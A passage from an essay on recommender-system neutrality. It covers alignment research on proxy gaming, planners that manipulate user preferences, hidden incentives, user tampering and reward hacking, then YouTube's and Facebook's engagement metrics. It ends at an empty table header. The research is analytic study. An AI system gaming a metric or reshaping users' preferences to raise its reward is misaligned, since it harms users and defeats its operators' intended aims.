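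Whether a feed can be neutral depends on which aim we mean. Once somebody has chosen *w* in the formula click + *w* × reply, the formula determines the order of any two posts that don't tie, and a machine can apply it without adding other values. But engineers can't derive how many clicks a reply is worth from an intended objective such as a happy user, so they need some further value to choose *w*.

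A system can follow its aim faithfully and still produce a bad result. In December 2016, the top Google result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page by the neo-Nazi group Stormfront that gave ten reasons why it didn't. A Google spokesperson explained that algorithms calculate how relevant a page is to the query. Phillips-Brown thinks this was the correct result for an engine that aims only at relevance, because a false answer can be just as relevant as a true one. The fault lay in the aim, and Google changed its rankings later that month.

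The same reasoning applies to a feed that maximizes engagement as its engineers asked. If it fills up with insults because insults engage people, it is neutral with respect to engagement, and critics who call it biased are making the wrong complaint. They should object instead to the company's choice of engagement as the goal. They may also have a complaint about honesty. Phillips-Brown distinguishes the aim an operator intends from the aim it states in public, and a system can meet one but not the other.

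### Value-laden, and still traced to people

Pitt suspects that talk of values in machines gives people something to blame other than themselves. Miller answers that calling technology neutral is just as good an excuse. He cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians. Speer said that because technology seemed morally neutral, they were "without any scruples about their activities." Heyndels also insists that blame belongs with human beings, and adds that designers can be at fault for not knowing what their products do.

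Pope Leo XIV takes a similar position in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) from May 2026. He writes that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. This contradicts the claim that technology has no values, but everyone on his list is human, so he still locates the danger in people, much as Pitt does. The list includes investors and regulators, whom the slogan about guns leaves out.

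Both answers are difficult to apply to the feed that learned to favor insults, because it is hard to say whose values the feed reflects. Its designers didn't ask for insults, its investors may never have heard of them, and many of the users who clicked might have preferred something else.

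## The case that optimizing systems pursue ends nobody chose

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, think a feed can favor insults without reflecting anybody's values. It may favor them only because they raise a number that somebody set the software to increase. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He thinks a social media feed designed to maximize the chance of a click can do better by changing what users like than by finding posts they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A feed could therefore make its users more extreme even though nobody at the company wanted that and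 the software has no politics.

Russell's argument depends only on a training process that keeps whatever raises the metric, so Andreessen's point that AI isn't alive doesn't rebut it. Russell does sometimes describe the software as if it were scheming. Computing's *Social media* quotes him as saying in the BBC's Reith Lectures that the algorithm, "like any rational entity," learns to modify the user's mind.

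The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes the passage from the book and calls the claim bold and surprising. The claim is surprising partly because Russell moves quickly from what a recommender could gain by changing people to what real recommenders do. Most alignment research on the question concerns what a recommender could gain.

Engagement is a proxy, and part of their case concerns what happens when a machine maximizes a proxy very well. This part doesn't involve changing anyone.

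### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. People usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a long watch time may be a good sign that people like a video, but once software chooses videos by watch time, the top of the list also fills up with videos that keep people watching by taking a long time to get to the point.

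*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) cites David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's analysis of four ways in which optimizing a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it. Three of them involve no cheating. Software that picks the posts with the highest predicted clicks tends to pick posts whose appeal the model has overestimated. A pattern can also hold in the ordinary range and fail outside it. People who use an app for an hour may like it more than people who use it for five minutes, but ten hours may not be better still. Or the measure and the goal may share a cause. Satisfied users may open an app often, but sending them more notifications won't make them more satisfied. The fourth way is the familiar one, in which people game the measure, like the writer who added an insult to post A to attract replies.

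### What the objective leaves out

Goodhart's law does not indicate how much harm to expect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell try to work this out for objectives that omit something people value. They compare the designers of AI systems to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved because his wish made no exception for food.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about several things, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the machine can get more of one thing only by giving up some of another. One of their examples is a recommender whose designer cares equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, so the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model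 represents by requiring that the squares of the four amounts add up to no more than 100. The designer tells the machine to maximize revenue and engagement quality, and leaves out diversity and well-being.

The table follows this example from an invented starting point, on the assumption that none of the four amounts can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | Total value |
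|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine does a lot of good, raising both its score and the total value. Anyone who checked on it halfway would probably conclude that the objective was sensible. After that the score keeps rising while the value falls, so a machine that was only fairly good at maximizing would have served the designer better. The worst trade comes last, when the machine gives up the remaining diversity and well-being to raise its score by 1%, which lowers the total value by about 12%.

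In this example the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where they can fall further. It has two conditions:

- Any change to the world that goes far enough, in whatever direction, is either impossible or bad for the person. (In mathematical terms, for every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded.)
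- At least one of the things that the objective omits can fall low enough.

When both conditions hold, a machine that maximizes its score will eventually bring the person down to any given level of value, however low, or below it. This is true of every continuous objective that rewards more of each thing it mentions and omits at least one thing, however the machine optimizes it. How far the omitted thing must be able to fall depends on the level chosen.

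Roughly speaking, the first condition holds if each additional unit of something is worth less relative to the resources it takes, as is true of most things people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if this condition fails, a machine can maximize at least one incomplete objective while the person's situation keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to Facebook, because it describes a machine that optimizes a fixed objective without limit. Operators revise their objectives all the time, as X did when it cut its weight for replies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision helps. If a person can change the objective at regular intervals, and each time picks the things that matter most at that moment, every round leaves the person better off, provided the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up.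 It also helps if the machine can hold constant whatever its objective leaves out, and the two remedies together lead to the best possible state.

A defender of neutrality could welcome this, because it means that whether the outcome is good or terrible depends on people paying attention. But the person in the model can see the whole state of the world, including the community's well-being. An operator without a good measure of well-being won't know when to revise the objective, however good their intentions.

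### The bowl of chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a hypothetical platform whose only aim is to make its users happy can still make them worse off, because it infers what they want from what they do. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could safely refill a bowl of salad, but chips are harder to judge. The guest may love them, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

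In their model each user has two selves. The patient self, which they call system 2, decides whether to open the app at all and thinks ahead. The impulsive self, system 1, just reaches for the next item, and the patient self can end the visit only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive one. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the patient self while it is still interested.
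- *W* is what the same time would be worth away from the app.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the patient self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self to go on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness."

A visit has two phases. In the first, the patient self is getting something out of it. This lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. In the second phase the patient self has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes time worth *W*. So

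average session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the patient self doesn't open the app. The table uses these formulas with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Average session (items) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
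| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the average session has doubled from 5 items to 10, but the user's benefit has doubled in one and halved in the other. A platform's owners can't tell which has happened from session length alone, however well they mean. If the platform makes the content slightly more moreish than in the last row, the user quits altogether, and engagement drops to zero after a steady climb.

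Nick Clegg has argued that Facebook thinks too long-term to offer people a sugar rush. The model partly supports him, since a platform that is too moreish loses the user. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, engagement peaks exactly where the user's net benefit reaches zero. At that point users keep coming back but benefit no more than they would from spending the time off the app, so a company can aim to keep its customers for twenty years and still do them very little good.

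In the model, maximizing engagement is close to the best thing a platform can do for its users if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Some content is both moreish and enjoyable, and a little more moreishness can then come with a real benefit to users. Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos may hold people's attention although one short video would have taught them more per minute. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that platforms find out which kind of content they have by asking people how they feel about the time they spent, but point out that surveys produce far less data than clicks.

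They also assume that the patient self's preferences are the ones that count. Kathleen Stock's objection to Clegg, that considered preferences may be no more trustworthy than impulses, applies here too. Someone who plans an evening of educational documentaries but happily watches cat videos instead may have been wrong to prefer the documentaries.

### A planner and its horizon

These models assume that users have fixed tastes. Russell claims that a recommender can do better by changing those tastes. Whether this helps depends on how far ahead the system optimizes.

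A hypothetical recommender shows a user one item at each step, either moderate or sensational. The user clicks on each moderate item with probability 0.5. The user clicks on each of the first two sensational items with probability 0.3, then acquires a taste for them and clicks on each later one with probability 0.8.

| Steps the system counts | Expected clicks, moderate only | Expected clicks, sensational only |
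|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

A one-step optimizer, which counts only the next click, always shows this user moderate items, because the user clicks on them with probability 0.5, compared with 0.3 for sensational items. A planner, which adds up expected clicks over several steps, switches to sensational items once its horizon reaches four steps. Over ten steps it gets 7.0 clicks instead of 5.0. Both systems maximize clicks from the same user and differ only in how many steps they count. No engineer has typed in a preference for sensational items or for changing anyone's taste.

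How quickly people's tastes change matters as much as the horizon. If it took *n* sensational items to create the taste instead of two, the planner would switch only when its horizon was longer than 5*n*/3 steps. So if a change of taste takes a year, a system with these click rates has to plan more than 20 months ahead for the change to be worth making.

A one-step optimizer can also end up serving sensational items. Some platforms mix in unfamiliar material, and if that material happens to include two sensational items, the user's taste changes. From then on, the one-step optimizer shows sensational items because they now draw more clicks. It has changed the user by accident, whereas the planner accepts fewer clicks at the start because changing the user brings more clicks later. Alignment researchers say that the planner, unlike the one-step optimizer, has an incentive to change the user.

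We can't tell from the example whether the change is bad. If "sensational" were replaced with "opera", the numbers would stay the same, but many people would be glad that a system kept recommending opera through two dull evenings until they learned to enjoy it. Both cases involve an induced preference shift, a change in what users want caused by the system's choices.

### How a short-sighted system can start to look ahead

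*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why the obvious precaution of building only one-step optimizers may not be enough. A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Its designers want the first, but the measure of accuracy rewards both. (Researchers have since documented the same kind of problem, known as reward hacking, in language models.) The incentive to change users is hidden if the training method gives the system no way to learn that changing them improves its accuracy. Krueger and colleagues investigated when a system starts to act on a hidden incentive.

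They tested this with a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. Here, a program plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains a full point on the next move. The researchers set the program to maximize only its current reward, so it should never cooperate. If it often does, it fails the test, because it is giving up current reward for future reward when nobody asked it to. Cooperation in this game, though usually a virtue, corresponds to the planner's two unpopular sensational items.

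Simple learning programs almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop, a second layer of learning that adjusts the first. They used population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side and, at regular intervals, the software replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate tended to have higher rewards at the end of an interval, so the software copied them. With large populations, programs often ended up cooperating. Nobody had changed the rewards, and each program was still learning only from its current move.

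Some programs failed even without an outer loop. In three out of five runs, Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. This is probably because a program's current move is usually similar to its last one. The reward for cooperating last time therefore tends to arrive when the program is cooperating again, and the program wrongly attributes it to the current move.

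The researchers also built a toy news recommender. Its simulated users became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and used the service more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster too. The users would have changed to some extent anyway, because the researchers had designed them to. The outer loop increased the change only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced it in less accurate ones.

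As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping," which moves each program to a different copy of its environment at every step. Any later benefit from changing an environment then goes to the next program placed there. This reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its original level in the simple tests, with some exceptions for small populations, but it didn't work well in the news simulation.

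A company could act as an outer loop without realizing it. Companies often run A/B tests, giving different groups of users different versions of a system and keeping the version that does best. If a company compares the versions by a month's engagement, it may select a ranking model that changes people's tastes, even though the model predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues didn't study A/B tests of this kind, but the principle is the same as in their population of programs. Someone reading the model's code would find only a one-step objective, and the managers who approved the winning version would know that engagement had gone up but not why.

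### A recommender that polarizes first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study systems that are supposed to look ahead using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Instead of a fixed horizon, such programs usually have a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. In the example with sensational items, a planner with no fixed horizon would switch if its discount factor were above about 0.63.

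Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering in two stages. User tampering is learnable if a system can influence what its users think or want and would increase its expected reward by doing so. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. The planner meets the second definition, because it would have learned to show only moderate items if nobody could acquire a taste for sensational ones. A planner that taught people to love opera would also meet it, so "tampering" is a rather loaded word for what the definition covers.

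Other alignment researchers had proposed ways to stop a machine from interfering with its own reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these don't help with recommenders. A recommender can change its users without interfering with its reward function, which still counts clicks in the same way.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender picks thirty articles in a row for each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on either of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarized. So they made seeing an article from the other side increase a user's chance of clicking on articles from their own, up to a limit of 0.75.

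The recommender learned to get more clicks by polarizing users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's political side. In the second quarter it showed mostly articles from the opposite side, which drew few clicks, and in the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, which by then drew many. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, including users it had not met in training. The centrist, whom it couldn't polarize, mostly got centrist articles.

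Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. The crude policy earned about as many clicks. They find this worrying because the recommender learned the polarizing strategy in repeated training runs, although a safer one would have done nearly as well. The result is also somewhat encouraging, since a company that ruled out such strategies might not lose much.

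The simulated recommender polarizes people by showing them the other side's articles. The more common worry is that feeds hide those articles. If both can polarize people, an operator can't prevent polarization simply by adding variety.

### Estimating the change in advance

To avoid changing its users for the worse, a company would need to predict how a new recommender would change them and judge which of those changes were harmful. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) offers a method for predicting the changes and a cautious substitute for judging them.

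The method starts with records of what users saw and what they chose. From these, a model learns to estimate each user's preferences, which can't be observed directly, and how they change in response to what the user sees. Engineers can then test a new recommender on simulated users before real people use it. Since nobody has a formula for a good change in preferences, Carroll and colleagues pick two outcomes they consider fairly safe and treat large departures from them as suspicious. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the recommender chose items at random, which the researchers call a natural shift. The researchers then train a recommender and penalize it for moving users away from both.

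They tested this on simulated users whose real preferences they knew. Users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, so a planner could gain by moving people toward those tastes, as Russell suggests. The table shows each recommender's engagement and how the same choices score by the tastes users had at the start and by the tastes they would have developed naturally.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by natural tastes |
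|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planner, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planner with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner without a penalty got the most engagement by turning its users into people who liked what it showed them. Judged by their original tastes, its choices had slightly negative value. The one-step optimizer changed users less, but still changed them. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier version of this work, makes the same point against relying on short-sighted systems. The penalty largely solved the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a company might disagree, because engagement was about 30% lower than with the other planner. It was only about 8% lower than with the one-step optimizer.

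In practice, engineers would have to estimate preferences because they couldn't observe the real ones. When the researchers also used estimates, many of the figures changed substantially, but the planner with the penalty still performed better than the one without it.

Neither safe option is a good ideal. A recommender that kept everyone's tastes where they started would never introduce anybody to opera, and an endless stream of random posts is a poor model of how tastes change naturally. Carroll and colleagues know this and treat the scores as a reason to investigate rather than a verdict. But somebody still has to decide which changes count as safe and how heavily to penalize the rest. The researchers gave their three scores equal weight. An engineer who makes that choice for a real platform is deciding what people should come to want, which is a bigger decision than how many clicks a reply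 is worth.

### From simulated users to real ones

These studies used simulated users, and in each one the researchers built in the effect that the recommender went on to exploit. Krueger and colleagues made interest grow with exposure, Kasirzadeh and Evans made their users easy to polarize, and Carroll and colleagues made some tastes more profitable than others. They all say so openly. The results still show that a learning system can find and use such an effect if it exists and the system is rewarded for later outcomes. The simulations can't establish whether real recommenders and real people meet those conditions. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurs in practice.

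Some recommenders in use are trained to plan ahead by getting credit for later results. Carroll and colleagues report a sharp rise in the use of reinforcement learning for recommendation, with notable work by YouTube and Meta and significant gains in real-world performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that platforms such as Facebook had begun to build it into their systems, and cite papers Facebook published in 2018 and 2020. However, we can't infer from a company's use of reinforcement learning how far ahead its system plans or what it controls. X's published formula has a one-step objective because it scores one post at a time.

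A system that counted clicks only until the end of a visit could gain clicks by putting someone in a bad mood, but not by changing their politics over a year. Even a system that counted clicks for long enough would have to learn from its records that a post shown last winter led to clicks this autumn. Narayanan observes that companies have no good way to measure a post's effect a year later, which is a reason to doubt that their software has found one. Fast changes are therefore more plausible, at least where a planner has to discover them. Slow changes could still happen by accident, as with the one-step optimizer, or because managers kept choosing the versions that did best over months.

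White (2024) doubts that software can influence people as easily as the theory suggests. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* criticizes the popular idea that apps seize control of our attention, and cites evidence that most targeted advertising fails. In a 2009 study, about 8% of users accounted for 85% of the clicks on ads, and a 2013 study of more than a million customers found little or no effect on people between 20 and 40. These findings are a good reason to doubt that apps hijack our brains, but they concern ads, which people mostly try to ignore. The alignment researchers' argument also doesn't depend on anyone losing control, since the user in the planner example clicks freely at every step. White does think that automated influence causes harm, but through its effect on people's values.

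Some alignment researchers had doubts too. Vendrov and Nixon, in an essay for the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most useful ways to do good, argued that improving recommenders was one of the best causes available, and listed political radicalization among the side effects of existing systems. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented that the evidence linking recommenders to concrete harms was weak and speculative. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting this, but said their main argument, that the work would help with aligning more powerful AI, didn't depend much on that evidence.

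They had little evidence on which to base an estimate of the harm. They estimated that people together spend 100 million years on these systems every year, assumed that better recommenders would improve that time by 1%, and calculated a loss of a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

Shah's criticism weakens Russell's claim about feeds' effects on people more than it weakens the argument about proxies. Clickbait shows how a proxy can fail without changing anyone. The claim that recommenders have changed what people want and made them more extreme needs evidence from real feeds, which researchers have since tried to collect with audits and field experiments.

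### Where the three positions part

People who think technology is neutral, people who think designers build their values into it, and alignment researchers can all accept that somebody wrote the objective and that the software has no mind. They disagree, or would have to disagree, on four points:

1. What the operators chose and what they knew. If a company picked its objective knowing what it would promote, defenders of neutrality have someone to blame and their critics have a value to point to in the code. The alignment researchers' account adds most where the operators neither wanted the outcome nor saw it coming.
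2. Whether the effect occurs. Russell needs recommenders that really do change people or spread things that their operators didn't ask for. If feeds mostly reflect what users bring to them, Clegg's advice to look in the mirror is sound.
3. Whether users want it. Clegg assumes that adults who keep scrolling endorse what they get. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the same scrolling can mean that they wish they had stopped. And if a feed has changed someone's tastes, it isn't obvious whether to ask the person who started using it or the one who uses it now.
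4. Whether an unchosen outcome removes responsibility. Even if nobody chose what a recommender does, somebody chose to run a machine that finds its own means, and may have kept it running after learning what it did. Measurements can't settle how much blame that deserves, though they can establish when the operator found out.

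## What YouTube and Facebook told their systems to maximize

Many of YouTube's and Facebook's records have become public, so it is easier to establish what these companies chose and knew than it is for other operators. Google engineers described YouTube's ranking model in a 2016 paper. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed a large collection of the company's internal documents. In 2026 lawyers suing both companies showed juries many more. Haugen and the lawyers were making a case against the companies, so these documents are better evidence of what someone knew on a certain date than of how the companies usually behaved.

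### YouTube stops counting clicks

In 2011 YouTube's engineers had their recommender maximize clicks, and views shot up. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), the team under Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, then noticed that people were switching from video to video instead of finishing long ones. The system also gave clickbait full credit for every click, so clicks no longer measured what the designers wanted.

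In March 2012 YouTube switched to maximizing watch time, and daily views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Business Insider. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reports that total viewing time also fell at first, while the average time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. That October YouTube started ranking search results by watch time too, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

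YouTube was probably serious about the problem, since a company doesn't easily cut its best-known number by a fifth. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the change was meant to reduce clickbait. But YouTube (2012) had given video makers another reason at the time. People were watching over 4 billion hours a month on the site, while the average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do." Both reasons can be sincere, since viewers who are tricked less often may well stay longer. But they support the same metric only as long as more viewing means better viewing.

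In 2013 YouTube set itself a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, according to *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026). Starting from four billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day, this required more than a sevenfold increase.

### How a model learns to count seconds

The ranking model that YouTube described in 2016 estimates how long a user will watch each candidate video. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube adapted a standard method for predicting clicks to do this.

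The standard method, logistic regression, estimates the odds of an event, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose YouTube shows a video's thumbnail 1,000 times and 20 people click. (Engineers call each showing an impression.) The odds of a click are 20/980, or about 0.02. In the weighted version, each clicked impression counts as many times as the number of seconds the person watched, and each unclicked impression counts once. If all 20 people watch for 300 seconds, the clicked impressions count for 6,000 and the others for 980, so

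learned odds = 6,000/980 ≈ 6.1

The true average is 6,000 seconds over 1,000 impressions, or 6.0 seconds per impression. The odds are thus a good estimate of expected watch time, although the method was made for yes-or-no questions. They are too high by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of impressions that people click on, so a click rate of 2% gives an error of about 2%.

The table compares this video with two other invented ones, each shown 1,000 times.

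| Video | Clicks | Seconds watched per click | True average (seconds per impression) | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary video | 20 | 300 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Three-hour conspiracy theory | 10 | 900 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

A system that maximizes watch time instead of clicks moves a video with a misleading thumbnail from first place to last, as YouTube wanted. But it also ranks a conspiracy theory video first, without taking its claims into account, even though only one person in a hundred clicks on it and those who do stop watching after fifteen minutes.

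The approximation can also make the learned objective differ slightly from the specified one. If 200 people click on a video and watch for 30 seconds each, the true average is again 6.0 seconds, but the learned odds are 6,000/800, or 7.5. The model would therefore rank this video above the ordinary one, even though both hold people's attention for equally long per impression, so a little of the old bias toward clicks remains. The error hardly matters when click rates are low, and engineers can calculate it in advance, so this is a mild example of an unchosen outcome.

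Better prediction also makes the choice of objective matter more. According to the blogger acolyer's (2016) summary of *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, the new networks predicted watch time better than the simpler methods the engineers compared them with. An engineer can make that kind of improvement without asking whether watch time is the right thing to predict.

### Two repairs for two problems

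YouTube later tried to correct for what watch time leaves out by surveying samples of viewers about videos they had watched. Goodrow explained in a 2021 company blog post that viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and that YouTube counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time." Since most people don't answer surveys, the company trained models to predict how they would have responded. In 2019 Fortune reported that YouTube was also working on a metric called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. YouTube also used its metrics to decide how to pay staff.

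Surveys can help identify videos that people regret watching, but not videos that misinform people who like them. Someone who believes the earth is flat may give a flat-earth video five stars. To address such cases, YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake cures for serious illnesses. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them by searching.

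To the extent that the recommender promoted conspiracy theories because they held people's attention, it was achieving the objective it had been given in a way nobody had chosen, and harm to people who never watched the videos was a side effect. Outside researchers have tried to measure the effect of the 2019 change. The announcement shows that by January 2019 the company knew of a problem and could act on it without changing its users. It is harder to say who knew earlier, because far less of YouTube's internal discussion has become public than Facebook's.

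### Facebook's meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its News Feed to encourage interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than talking to one another, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found another motive in their Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. An employee gave both motives in a training video, arguing that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

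Facebook therefore wanted some mixture of well-being and a more active platform. It turned this objective into a points system for "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5 points, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30 points. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

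Facebook had predicted some of the effects. Time on the platform fell, the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly found that more people used Facebook each day. Publishers lost traffic, a side effect that Facebook had warned was possible and had accepted. Hagey and Horwitz cite data from the firm Comscore showing that traffic fell 13% at BuzzFeed and 46% at Breitbart in the first half of 2018.

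Facebook had not planned for the other consequences. That summer, its data scientists surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. In the fall, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, the comments alone would have counted for as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. The multipliers varied with the relationship between the people interacting, but the formula did not account for whether the interaction was pleasant.

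In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported complaints they had heard from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works.'" Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

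None of this is a controlled measurement. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in a different algorithm, and a party that has turned to negative campaigning has a good reason to blame Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it covers the fifteen months after clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angry anyway. Still, the complaints came from several countries and matched what Facebook's own data scientists were finding. The data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares," which the new ranking favored.

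Of the four kinds of unchosen outcome, the Facebook case is mainly a proxy that stopped serving its purpose and then got worse as people adapted to it. Facebook treated comments as a sign of meaningful conversation, but once parties and publishers knew how much comments counted, they wrote posts to provoke them. The case also involved a side effect, the harm to politics outside Facebook.

### The fixes that waited

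In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares," posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Employees later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI." This part boosted a post if the system predicted that people would keep sharing and commenting on it as it passed from user to user, so the formula rewarded predicted reactions from later users as well as from the person viewing the feed.

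In early tests, weakening this boost for posts about health and civic matters reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it. In a memo that April, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political content.

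The memo records a decision in which Facebook put a metric ahead of the metric's purpose. Facebook had created MSI to find posts that brought people together. Its employees now had evidence that one component of MSI helped spread falsehoods, but the company kept that component in most of the feed because removing it might lower MSI.

"Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, wrote in reply to Hagey and Horwitz. He added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company had a team to track down such exploits. Stone's reply is reasonable, but it answers a much bigger claim than the one in the memos, which was that the change had made the platform angrier. Backstrom's point is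 close to what alignment researchers say about proxies. It makes the outcome sound normal, but it also means that Facebook should have expected something like it.

### What an angry face was worth

The clearest record is of the weight Facebook gave to emoji reactions. In 2016 it added five of them to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation that also used Haugen's documents, reports that from 2017 the ranking algorithm treated each reaction as worth five likes. In public the company said that reactions counted "a little more than likes." It reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and indicated a stronger response. It also tended to set high weights on new features it wanted people to use.

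| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Value of a love reaction, in likes |
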